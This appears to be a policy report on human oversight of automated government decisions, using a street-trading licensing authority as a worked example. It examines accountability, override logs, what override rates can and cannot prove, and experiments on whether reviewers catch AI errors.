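*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can demand an explanation. For the licensing officer, the forum might be a tribunal or a committee of councillors. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes what the actor needs in order to explain a decision. It draws on a debate about autonomous weapons, in which philosophers argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. In practice, the person must understand how the system reaches its output and be able to intervene. Whether the officer can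 answer for the refusal therefore depends on whether they understood the score of 78 and weighed it, not on whether the refusal was right.

A hearing matters most when the applicant knows something that the file doesn't show. Suppose the ice-cream seller's file contains six complaints, all from the owner of a rival kiosk. The seller could explain this in two sentences, but only to someone who is listening and might change their mind. An arrangement provides a hearing only if something the applicant could say would change the result. Many sign-off arrangements don't, and nobody notices, because the officer works from the file and never contacts the applicant.

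It is less clear that the listener has to be human. A language model can read the seller's letter and revise its recommendation. If responding to reasons is all that matters, tests could show whether the model does it well enough. But some people think the authority owes applicants a hearing from another person before it takes away their livelihood, even if the system never makes a mistake, and no test result can refute that view.

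### Whether people can do what the policies ask

The best-known attack on human oversight concerns error correction. Ben Green (2021), a technology policy scholar, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they ask for oversight people are unable to perform. He also argued that, by assuming people can perform it, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial tools without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors escape accountability for harm by pointing to the human overseer.

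The two claims need different evidence. The claim about people would be false if reviewers working under ordinary conditions caught most errors without many false overrides, and Green treats whether oversight can be improved as an open empirical question. Workload is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark to the *Financial Times*, about systems such as Gmail's spam protection, that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. Extra staff could fix that, but they couldn't help a reviewer who lacks the information to recognise an error.

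The claim about legitimacy is harder to prove. It implies that agencies adopt tools they would have rejected or repaired if they couldn't promise human review. A survey of policies can show that agencies make this promise, but not that it changed what they bought. Showing that would require procurement records, or a comparison with agencies that had to defend a similar tool without the promise. If the licensing authority would have bought its software anyway, the weak review did not cause the purchase, though it may still have reassured the public.

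Green wants to move the main check from the individual officer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight. Both justifications would then need approval through democratic public review. Before buying its system, the licensing authority would have to confront the fact that 30% of the recommended refusals are wrong. That would be much better than hoping officers notice the errors in ten minutes per file. The proposal assumes that competent people take part in the public review, since councillors could also rubber-stamp a 200-page justification without reading it.

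Reviewers don't have to be better than the machine overall to catch its mistakes, if they have separate information and enough time to use it. The EDPS quotes an older argument for doubting reviewers, from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. That seems right if the reviewer has only the data the system has already used. But a reviewer with other information can still spot an appeal judgment that the software missed, even if they would make many more mistakes than the software across 10,000 files.

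The EDPS breaks the general worry down into twelve assumptions it considers mistaken or unsafe. They concern the technology, how people interact with it, and how people behave.

| Assumption | How it can fail | The EDPS's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system will operate under the expected conditions | Real conditions vary more than designers anticipated | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
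| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to hand them over | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Recommendations frame the options | Radiologists became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Automation bias can make the supervision empty | Durham police often followed their risk tool |
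| Reviewers have authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified | An advisory group had no power to alter England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | The combination can add their weaknesses together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a flight-control system |
| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Poor screens, heavy workloads or managers can obstruct them | Some managers of Polish job-centre advisers discouraged overrides |
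| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong output more convincing | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments after wrong, simply explained advice |
| Oversight can make up for a flawed system | Errors may be subtle, and the organisation may neglect testing | Doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | They may have no protocol or training | Basque judges and police were unsure how to use a violence risk score |
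| Reviewers are able to do it | Attention lapses, and sudden takeovers are difficult | The safety driver of an Uber test car was distracted before a fatal crash |
| Reviewers intend to protect the people affected | Targets may reward something else | Australian staff processed Robodebt notices under pressure for volume |

Some of these examples are more relevant to a licensing authority than others. The Tesla and Uber drivers had to react immediately, whereas an officer can reread a file. The exam case involved an outside advisory group without power, so it doesn't show that reviewers with power were afraid to use it. The Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff were in a situation much closer to the officer's, since they handled individual files while managers discouraged disagreement or demanded speed. The EDPS shows that each assumption can fail, but doesn't estimate how often.

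An authority can therefore test most of the assumptions on its own system. It might ask experts to decide a few hundred of the 8,000 applications on which the system was confident from scratch. If they find almost no errors, the authority has some evidence that the system refers the difficult cases for human review. Intentions are harder to test, because a manager who sets a target of 45 files a day may sincerely believe that officers are free to disagree with the system.

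The EDPS treats reducing risk as the primary objective of oversight, which explains why its list of twelve mistakes includes so little about hearings. An authority could avoid all twelve without an officer speaking to an applicant.

### Who takes the blame

Naming a responsible person can also backfire. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology at that person's expense.

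One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the original fault and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

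Elish describes American certification standards under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a crash results from bad interaction between pilot and autopilot, as she argues happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. A licensing office's software contract could have the same effect if it states that every output is advisory and that an officer must verify it. Every wrong refusal would then be the officer's error by definition.

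Her claim covers public perceptions of blame, particularly in America, but not legal liability. She also accepts that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer, so she is not arguing against automation.

She also doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain.

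The licensing officer's position partly resembles both cases. Wrong refusals usually come to light slowly, which gives investigators time to look beyond the officer. But unlike the Therac-25 technicians, the officer had the file and signed the letter. A court challenge in England would normally name the authority rather than the officer, so the officer has more to fear from a disciplinary hearing or press coverage than from the court.

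The concept does not excuse every reviewer. It is fair to blame an officer who had enough time, training and authority but didn't read the file. Elish's argument would also be weaker for public agencies if inquiries into failed systems regularly blamed ministers and suppliers rather than front-line staff. The argument is strongest where an organisation has named a reviewer and specified little else, which seems to be common. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that the literature often refers to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule.

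### Accountability for the whole process

Some financial regulators think the named person should be further up the organisation. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had suggested that when financial institutions use generative AI, retaining overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. They argued that checking individual outputs is not enough to manage the risk, and that firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before they used the technology. An earlier version of the article attributed the view to the Bank and IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators.

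Suppose a bank uses AI to draft replies to 50,000 complaints a year. Under the loop model, staff approve each reply. Under the accountability-first model, one executive is responsible for whether the bank answers complaints properly, and must decide how to test the system, which replies need approval and when to switch the system off. That executive can see, for example, that the system mishandles complaints about bereavement, while each employee sees only a few odd drafts.

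Firms have made similar points. At roundtables in late 2025, participants said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system may do (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of the group, which the Bank convenes, also expected the idea to come under strain as firms adopt agents. These were the participants' opinions, not the Bank's. Firms know best whether they can check every output, but they also save money if regulators stop expecting them to. Their views are therefore better evidence that such checks are impractical than that removing them is safe.

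The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report, is less dismissive of keeping a human in the loop. It gives firms a non-binding list of six forms of oversight. One is human approval of every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Another is a right for customers to contest the output. Whatever form a firm chooses, the people involved need enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The FSB adds that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

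The accountability-first view assumes that the executive who answers for the whole process can find out how it performs, can change it, and will suffer if it goes badly wrong. Incentives matter as well as knowledge and authority, because an executive who earns a bonus for cutting staff has a reason not to look too closely at the error rate. If regulators never penalise anyone, or the executive knows only what the supplier reports, the arrangement is no better than having an officer sign decisions without reading them. The view would be seriously weakened if firms with clearly accountable executives made as many harmful errors as other firms.

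Even if it works, it mainly makes someone answerable and helps correct errors across the system. The head of licensing may be able to explain the refusal threshold to a committee, but the ice-cream seller still has no one to tell about the rival kiosk.

### Letting AI decide openly

An authority could also admit that the machine decides and let people contest the result. This is most attractive for decisions that involve little judgement, such as renewing a licence when the trader has paid the fee and has valid insurance. Although Green criticises human oversight, he accepts solely algorithmic decisions when they need little discretion and the tool is trustworthy. This approach is much less suitable for deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to trade.

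Open automation is honest, and it can also free up time for better hearings. Reviewing each of 10,000 files for ten minutes takes almost 1,700 hours. Hearing each of the 200 refused applicants who asked for a human in the earlier example for two hours takes 400. Each of those applicants gets twelve times as much attention, from someone who has heard their side, and the authority still saves about three-quarters of the time.

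Green also sets out the reply that review after the decision puts the burden on the person harmed. That person has to realise something is wrong, find out how to object, and wait, perhaps until the trading season is over. People with advisers, good English and free time are also likely to contest decisions more often, so the correction may miss those who need it most.

How much this matters depends partly on how many wrongly refused people object. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose that 150 of the 200 people who challenge their refusals were wrongly refused, and officers correct 135 of those cases. Under routine sign-off, suppose instead that officers catch 40% of the wrong refusals, or 120. That leaves 180 people, few of whom will suspect that software decided. If one in ten of them successfully appeals, another 18 get their licences, bringing the total to 138.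 The two systems correct almost the same number of errors, but sign-off corrects most of them before the applicants lose any trading time.

These figures are invented, and small changes to them would alter the comparison. If only 30 of the wrongly refused applicants contested, open automation would be far worse. If officers caught just 5% of errors, routine sign-off would correct 15 refusals and might discourage people from contesting the rest. An authority can investigate its own case by re-deciding a random sample of uncontested refusals. A high error rate among them would be strong evidence that the right to contest is not protecting people. If nearly all were correct, the objection about the burden would be much weaker.

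An authority that wants to avoid this burden could automate the 9,000 grants and have officers decide the 1,000 refusals after contacting the applicants. The refusals would take 500 hours at 30 minutes each. But officers would not review the 200 applicants whom the system wrongly recommends for a licence. Those applicants have no reason to complain, and the customers and neighbours who might object may have no right to contest the grant.

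## What override logs record and what they can prove

An organisation that says people make its decisions may eventually have to prove it, usually with an override log. If the log shows that officers sometimes depart from the AI's recommendation and give sensible reasons, the AI did not settle those cases. The organisation then also suggests that officers were equally free to depart from the recommendation in all the other cases and chose not to. The log supports this much less, because the entry for a case where the officer agreed may record little more than a name and a click.

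### One entry, field by field

Suppose the system recommends refusing the ice-cream seller a licence because of the six complaints in the file. The officer phones the seller, hears about the rival kiosk, checks who sent the complaints and grants the licence. A complete log entry for this case has eight fields.

| Field | In this case | What an auditor can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case | Street-trading application 4117 | Which decision this is, and whether every application has an entry |
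| System version | Model 3.2, refusal threshold 70 | Which system produced the recommendation, and with what settings |
| Inputs shown | Score, summary and complaints; the officer also opened the full file | What the officer could have known |
| Recommendation | Refuse, score 78 | What the AI recommended |
| Reviewer | A named officer with delegated power to grant or refuse | Who decided, and whether they had the authority |
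| Times | File opened 10:02, decision 10:19, letter sent 14:00 | Whether the officer decided before the result took effect |
| Decision | Grant | Whether the officer followed the recommendation |
| Reason | All six complaints came from the owner of a rival kiosk | Why the officer departed from it |

The case number lets an auditor check whether the log is missing cases. If 10,000 people applied and the log has 9,400 entries, someone needs to explain what happened to the other 600.

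The system version matters because settings change. If the authority lowers the refusal threshold from 70 to 65 in June, overrides before and after the change concern different systems, so the average for the year doesn't accurately describe either one. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a classification of the ways organisations fall short of the EU's AI Act, treats logs with no link to the system version as a separate fault because nobody can reproduce the output from them.

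"Inputs shown" is the hardest field to fill in later. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed, and whether the clinician could still intervene. Phiri believes that many organisations could show the override and far fewer could show the rest. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding, but the same problem could easily arise in the licensing office. If the appeal judgment that quashed a conviction reached the file three days after the refusal, anyone who opens the file today will think the officer ignored it.

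In a reply to the post, Priem points out that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so the organisation must record them then. One such fact is whether the officer could still change the result. If the software sent the refusal letter at 10:15 and the officer clicked "grant" at 10:19, the log contains an override that changed nothing. An auditor therefore needs to know when the decision took effect as well as when the officer clicked.

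The reviewer field should identify a person, not a shared account such as "licensing-team-2". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. The IAPP wants them to show who the reviewer is, what authority that person has, which events should make them intervene, and how they escalate a problem.

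The decision field needs more than two values, because an officer may be unsure and pass the file to a senior colleague, or may not get to it before a deadline. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a draft technical standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording work that people and AI agents share. It gives abstention and escalation their own entries to keep them distinct from timeouts. Without that distinction, a log might count an unopened file as an agreement.

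None of the eight fields shows that the officer read anything. CHAP can attach a digital signature to an approval and preserve it for years, but Shahid and colleagues state that it does not protect against a person who approves without reading. The recorded times are limited evidence. Nobody can read a forty-page file in eight seconds, but an hour between opening and approval doesn't prove that the officer read the file, because they may have left it open during lunch.

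### What regulators expect organisations to record

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, sets out the clearest expectation in the UK, which is that organisations log when and why a reviewer overrides an AI decision. A second item covers logging reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, which would include decisions that agree with the AI. The toolkit presents these as ways to meet the regulator's expectations, so an organisation could satisfy an auditor by other means.

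The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 adds that an organisation "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". The sentence applies to every decision the organisation attributes to a person and doesn't mention overrides.

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, written before the 2025 Act changed the law, treats analysis of why and how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output as a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Frequent agreement is not a problem by itself, since the system may usually be right, but it becomes one when the organisation has no other evidence of genuine review. The Information Commission will now judge such cases, having taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026,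 according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, which covers record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The article doesn't list the fields to record for most systems, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

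Article 12 requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. They don't have to record what those people concluded or why.

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, as Driouich and colleagues note. *Article 26*, the European Commission's online text of the deployer's duties, sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, for logs under their control. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

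The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute about a licence. A trader refused in March might not learn until October that software scored the application. If the licensing authority deleted its logs in September, it would have met the minimum but would have no record of what the officer saw. It is sensible for the authority to keep logs at least until the time to appeal or complain has passed and any case has ended. But the logs contain personal information, which under data protection law the authority shouldn't keep longer than it needs.

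The delay to December 2027, which the Parliament and the member states adopted on 29 May, covers these duties too. Firms that follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply. But only one standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. Until the others appear, firms have to work out for themselves what a good log contains.

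### Logs of events and records of reasons

An authority could comply with Article 12 without knowing why its officers made their decisions. The system might accurately record that model 3.2 received application 4117 at 09:58, produced a score of 78 and displayed it at 10:02. An engineer can use this log of system events to find a fault, but it doesn't show what the officer thought of the score, which is what a refused trader wants to know.

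Driouich and colleagues, researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, check logs for the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. Their list has no field for the operator's decision or the reason for it. They call the listed fields mandatory, although Article 12 itself doesn't list them. Their classification puts human oversight in a separate category, and a firm that organises its compliance work the same way could end up with good event logs and a good oversight policy but nothing connecting the two.

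In many offices, the AI system produces the score and a separate case-management system stores the officer's decision. The retention duty in Article 26 covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, so it probably doesn't cover a reason that an officer types into the case-management system. An authority should at least use the same case number in both systems and keep both sets of records for the same period.

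Shiraki, another contributor to the forum discussion, proposes a record with four parts to fill this gap. It would state what question the person was deciding, what they were trying to protect, what limits applied at that moment, and why they reached the result, including the alternatives they considered and what remained uncertain. For the ice-cream seller, the question would be whether the seller was fit to trade, not how likely complaints were. But officers who had to write all four parts for each of 45 files a day would soon reuse the same paragraphs, so the full version makes more sense for refusals and difficult cases.

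### Older logs in lending and medicine

Banks have recorded overrides of credit scores for decades. If a bank sets its cut-off at 620, a loan officer who lends to someone with a score of 600 makes a "low-side" override, and one who turns away someone with a score of 680 makes a "high-side" override. The bank normally records a reason code for each. Regulators have long expected banks to monitor how many overrides they make and how the resulting loans perform. Regulators also worry that officers might make exceptions more readily for some groups of customers than for others.

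Lenders' logs are more informative because borrowers eventually repay or default. After two years, a bank can compare its low-side overrides with loans just above the cut-off to see whether its officers judged well. It can't do the same for high-side overrides, because those applicants never received a loan. The licensing authority can likewise learn only from the licences it grants. If the ice-cream seller trades for a year without trouble, the officer was probably right to override the refusal. But when an officer overrides a recommended grant, the applicant never opens a stall, so the authority can't find out whether the officer was right.

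Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor who orders a drug that may interact with another drug or trigger an allergy, and it often asks for a reason if the doctor goes ahead. Doctors override these alerts very often, partly because many concern risks that are minor or that the doctor already knows about. The recorded reasons are often poor, such as a stock phrase like "will monitor" or a few characters typed to close the box.

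A hospital whose doctors constantly override the machine and give a reason each time appears to have everything an override log is supposed to show. Many of those overrides may be correct. But a doctor who has dismissed ninety harmless warnings is likely to dismiss the next one just as quickly, harmless or not. A high override rate can therefore come from people who dismiss everything, just as a low one can come from people who accept everything.

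### What an override rate implies

Some simple algebra shows how much an override rate can and can't establish. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the false override rate, meaning the share of right recommendations that reviewers override. The override rate *r* is then

*r = ec + (1 − e)f*

The first term is the correct overrides, and the second is the incorrect ones. Since the second term can't be negative, the catch rate can't exceed *r/e*. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and officers override 3%, they catch at most 60% of the errors.

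For yes/no decisions, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f*

which is the errors that reviewers missed plus the errors that they introduced. The running example has 10,000 applications, 500 wrong recommendations and 300 overrides. All four offices in the table below would report the same 3% override rate.

| Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions after review |
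| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0% | 300 | 0 | 200 (2%) |
| 40% | about 1% | 200 | 100 | 400 (4%) |
| 22% | 2% | 110 | 190 | 580 (5.8%) |
| 0% | about 3.2% | 0 | 300 | 800 (8%) |

Without review, the authority would make 500 wrong decisions. The first office more than halves that number, and the third increases it. Even an outsider who knows the AI's exact error rate can't distinguish these offices by override rate alone.

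Substituting the first formula into the second gives a final error rate of *e + r − 2ec*, which is lower than *e* only if *ec* is more than half of *r*. This means review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers are right in more than half of their overrides, since every override of a yes/no decision either removes an error or adds one.

The authority can therefore find out whether its review helps without knowing the AI's error rate. It could give experts a random sample of 100 of the 300 overridden files, without telling them what the system recommended or what the officer decided. If the experts side with the officer in 70, officers probably corrected about 210 errors and introduced about 90, a net gain of 120. The authority can't calculate a catch rate from that sample, because the errors officers missed are among the 9,700 files where they agreed with the system. To estimate those,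 it could have the experts re-decide a sample of the agreed files too, or it could use seeded errors.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes only two possible outcomes. A licence can also come with conditions, so an officer might replace a wrong refusal with the wrong condition, and the override would still count as successful in the log. If wrongly refusing someone a livelihood is much worse than wrongly licensing a slightly careless trader, the authority should do the calculation separately for refusals and grants.

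Reporting overrides of refusals and overrides of grants separately is still useful. In the earlier example, the system recommended 1,000 refusals, 300 of them wrong, and 9,000 grants, 200 of them wrong. Suppose 240 of the 300 overrides turned grants into refusals and only 60 turned refusals into grants. Officers then corrected at most 60 of the 300 wrong refusals, or 20%, although the combined figures of 300 overrides and 500 errors allowed a catch rate of up to 60%. An authority that publishes only a combined override rate could report it accurately and still conceal that its officers mostly override the system to refuse more people.

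Low override rates are more informative than high ones. If officers override 0.5% of recommendations and the AI is wrong in 5%, they catch at most one error in ten, however good their reasons look. A slightly different error rate changes this little. At 4%, the maximum would be one in eight. An override log can therefore prove that a review is weak if someone has separately measured the AI's error rate on similar cases, but the override rate alone can't prove that a review is strong. This limits what can be concluded from the override rates that agencies publish, which usually come without an error rate.

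The same reasoning works for individual officers. If ten officers each receive 1,000 files at random, each should have about 50 wrong recommendations. An officer with only two overrides can't have caught more than about 4% of them. The ICO toolkit calls for a process to re-review or overturn decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer", and comparing override counts would be an easy way to find officers to check. The counts alone can't identify a rogue reviewer, because an officer with 80 overrides might be the only careful one or might dislike street traders.

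Running the system silently for a period provides a baseline for the override log. CHAP includes a "shadow" mode, in which the system records its output but does not deliver it. The licensing authority could run its system in this mode for three months while officers decide as before. Suppose officers' decisions differ from the hidden recommendations in 8% of cases, but officers override only 3% of recommendations after the system goes live. If the applicants and officers are otherwise similar, seeing the recommendation changed the result in at least 5% of cases. This comparison is better evidence than any single log entry of whether an officer would have refused the applicant anyway. It doesn't show whether the influence was good or bad, since the system may have prevented mistakes by the officers.

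### When only disagreement needs a reason

With most override logs, reviewers have to give a reason only when they disagree with the recommendation. This focuses the record on the most interesting cases, but it also makes disagreeing take longer than agreeing. Suppose agreeing takes one click and overriding takes four minutes of typing. An officer with ten minutes per file would spend 40% of that time documenting an override. Late in the afternoon, that may be enough to make the officer accept a recommendation in a borderline case. If so, the log is not a neutral measure, because requiring a reason reduces the number of overrides it records.

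Recording reasons only for overrides also means that the log lacks reasons for the decisions people usually dispute. If officers override 300 of 10,000 recommendations, the log explains those 300 but not the 9,700 they accepted. The trader who wants to know whether anyone considered the rival kiosk will usually be asking about one of the 9,700.

In its older guidance, the ICO recommends training reviewers to explain why they accept an output as well as why they reject one. But two extra minutes on each of 45 files takes an hour and a half of the officer's day, and many of the reasons will amount to "I agree with the assessment". It is better to ask the officer for something specific to the file, such as the fact that counted most and where they found it. An officer can write "Insurance certificate on page 12, valid until March" quickly, but would find it hard to do so without opening page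 12.

An authority could also require reasons for all refusals, whatever the recommendation, and for a random tenth of grants. In the running example, officers would write about 1,900 reasons a year instead of 10,000. For the applicants with the most to lose, refusing would then take officers as much effort as overriding, but officers would still find it easier to accept a recommended grant than to reject it.

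### Reasons written afterwards

An officer's reason for an override is poor evidence of what the officer thought at the time if it was written three weeks later, when a complaint arrived. Shiraki warns that unless the record states in advance what the person was trying to protect, the reason "can easily be rewritten after the fact to match the outcome". In hindsight, an officer can cite "public safety" or "professional judgement" to justify nearly any result.

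Software can prevent some of this. The authority can require the reason before the letter goes out and lock the entry afterwards. CHAP lets each entry include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so an auditor can see that the log was tampered with. Officers correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

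Someone who controls the whole system could alter an entry in a log like this and rebuild the unsigned chain from that point onwards. Shahid and colleagues therefore add optional signatures from each participant and receipts from an outside body. They also acknowledge that an unalterable log conflicts with privacy duties if it contains sensitive material, and recommend storing such material elsewhere and keeping only a reference and a hash in the log. But once the authority deletes the original file, the hash can only confirm a copy that somebody else kept.

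Even if the entry is locked, an officer may have seen "refuse, 78", accepted it, and only then looked through the file for a reason to record. The time on the entry would be accurate but would not reveal this. To help distinguish reasons that led to a decision from those found afterwards, the authority could have officers record a provisional view before they see the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. The log would then show whether the recommendation changed their minds, and in which direction.

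If generative AI drafts the refusal letter, the log may store the draft's reasons as the officer's own. Ten thousand well-written explanations would then look like strong evidence of human reasoning, even if the officers wrote none of them. The log should mark which text the AI wrote and which the officer wrote.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

An override rate also depends on what the organisation divides by. Suppose the system processes 10,000 applications and sends only the 2,000 uncertain ones to officers, who override 120 recommendations. The authority can report an override rate of 6%, which is accurate for the cases that officers saw. Across all 10,000 applications, the rate is 1.2%, and if 5% of all recommendations are wrong, officers corrected at most 120 of the 500 errors, or 24%. Neither the 1.2% nor the 24% can be calculated from the log of the 2,000 reviewed cases alone.

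CHAP includes an example policy that creates such gaps. For ordinary tasks in full operation, a person fully reviews the output if the model's confidence is below 0.70 and spot-checks it if it is between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85 or above, the policy permits sampling or no review. The model generates this confidence figure itself, and Shahid and colleagues make no claim about what any given value means. If the model were highly confident in wrong outputs about market traders who move house, the policy would route those cases away from the people who could notice the errors.

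They propose logging the routing as a separate decision, along with the signals, the policy and the reason for the chosen depth of review. An auditor can then count how many cases skipped review and why. The count doesn't measure errors among those cases, so the authority would still need experts to re-decide a sample.

Applications that software returns as incomplete need an entry in the log too. The simplest check is to compare the number of people who applied with the total number of grants, refusals and returns.

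### Edited drafts

Overrides are easy to define when the AI recommends "grant" or "refuse". When it writes a draft, the reviewer can change the decision without appearing to reject anything. Suppose the system drafts a letter granting an ice-cream seller a licence from 1 May, and the officer changes the date to 1 August. The log records an approval with a small edit, even though the seller can't trade for most of the summer.

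An override rate can also overstate how often officers disagree with the AI. If the log counts any edit as an override, and officers correct only the punctuation in 4,000 of 10,000 letters, the override rate is 40% even though they questioned none of the decisions.

CHAP deals with this by recording more than the final text. When a reviewer edits a draft, it also keeps the original draft, a structured list of the changes, the reviewer, the reason, any labels, the relevant policies and the time. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer worded the same decision better or substituted a different one. Shahid and colleagues point out that the two call for different fixes. Many rewordings suggest that the system reaches the right decision but expresses it badly, while many substitutions suggest that its judgement is poor.

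The flag is less reliable than the rest of the record, because someone has to decide how to set it and the draft standard leaves its exact meaning open. In the paper's own example, a customer's order arrived damaged, and the reviewer replaced a stiff sentence in the draft reply with a sympathetic one. The reviewer also added a sentence saying they had requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The written reason is about the tone, and the flag marks the decision as unchanged. But the decision arguably did change, because the customer may now get money. One of the entry's labels mentions the credit, but an auditor who only counted flags would miss it.

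A safer design records the outcome separately from the text of the letter. Before the officer opens the draft, the system stores the proposed result in fields such as grant or refuse, start date, conditions and amount. The officer fills in the same fields for the final decision, and the software compares the two sets. Any difference counts as an override, even if the officer doesn't consider it one, but rewording the letter without changing the values doesn't. An auditor should still read a sample of letters, because an officer could keep every proposed value and add a sentence that discourages the applicant from trading at all.

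### Decisions based on the log

Organisations also use override logs to decide how much review a system needs. CHAP describes moving a system from shadow mode to a trial, in which a person reviews every result, and then to production, in which the organisation may review only some results. Its sample rule for moving up a stage requires the override rate to be below a maximum, so weak review that produces few overrides can help a system qualify for less review.

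An office that signs everything unread has an override rate of zero and passes that test more easily than a careful office. Its system then moves to a stage with even less review, although nobody reviewed its earlier recommendations. The sample rule has other conditions, including a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations and approval by a responsible person. But incidents become known mainly when somebody notices them, and the approving manager will probably be looking at the same log. Agreement between officers and the system in shadow mode is much better evidence for promotion, because officers make those decisions without seeing the system's output.

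Setting a minimum override rate would not solve the problem. If a manager announces that a healthy office overrides 3% of recommendations, an officer with only two overrides at the end of the month can override a few borderline files to catch up. Most of these would be false overrides, so the office would meet the target but make more wrong decisions.

Developers may also retrain the system on the log, treating each override as a correction. In the third office in the table above, 190 of the 300 overrides were mistakes, so almost two-thirds of these "corrections" would train the system on wrong answers. The ICO toolkit covers this risk and recommends controls to stop reviewers from introducing errors into the system's future decisions. Shahid and colleagues also warn against assuming that overrides are correct, since reviewers can be biased, rushed or inconsistent. Agreements are at least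 as unreliable as overrides when used as training data. If officers approve 9,700 recommendations without checking them and developers count each approval as confirmation, the system learns from its own output, including every error the officers missed.

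## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers can measure how many wrong recommendations reviewers accept, which override logs don't show, by testing reviewers on cases with known answers. In these experiments, reviewers usually catch some of the AI's errors and accept many others. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, their overrides often make the results worse. Much of the recent evidence comes from doctors, and little from officials who decide cases like licence applications.

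### How the experiments work

In the fullest version of the design, people judge a set of cases alone, the AI judges the same cases, and then people judge them with the AI's recommendations. Some recommendations are wrong, either because the AI made mistakes or because the researchers planted them. Suppose licensing officers get 80 of 100 test files right on their own, the AI gets 90 right, and officers who see its recommendations get 86 right. The AI helped the officers get six more files right, but the licensing authority would have made four fewer mistakes by following every recommendation than by letting officers override them.

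If the law requires an officer to decide anyway, the authority needs to know whether officers decide better with the AI than without it. If the authority presents officers as a safeguard against the AI's errors, it needs to compare officers using the AI with the AI alone. Many experiments leave out this second comparison.

Unlike most field data, experiments can also show whether a recommendation caused a mistake, because researchers can give the same file to similar people with no recommendation or with a correct one.

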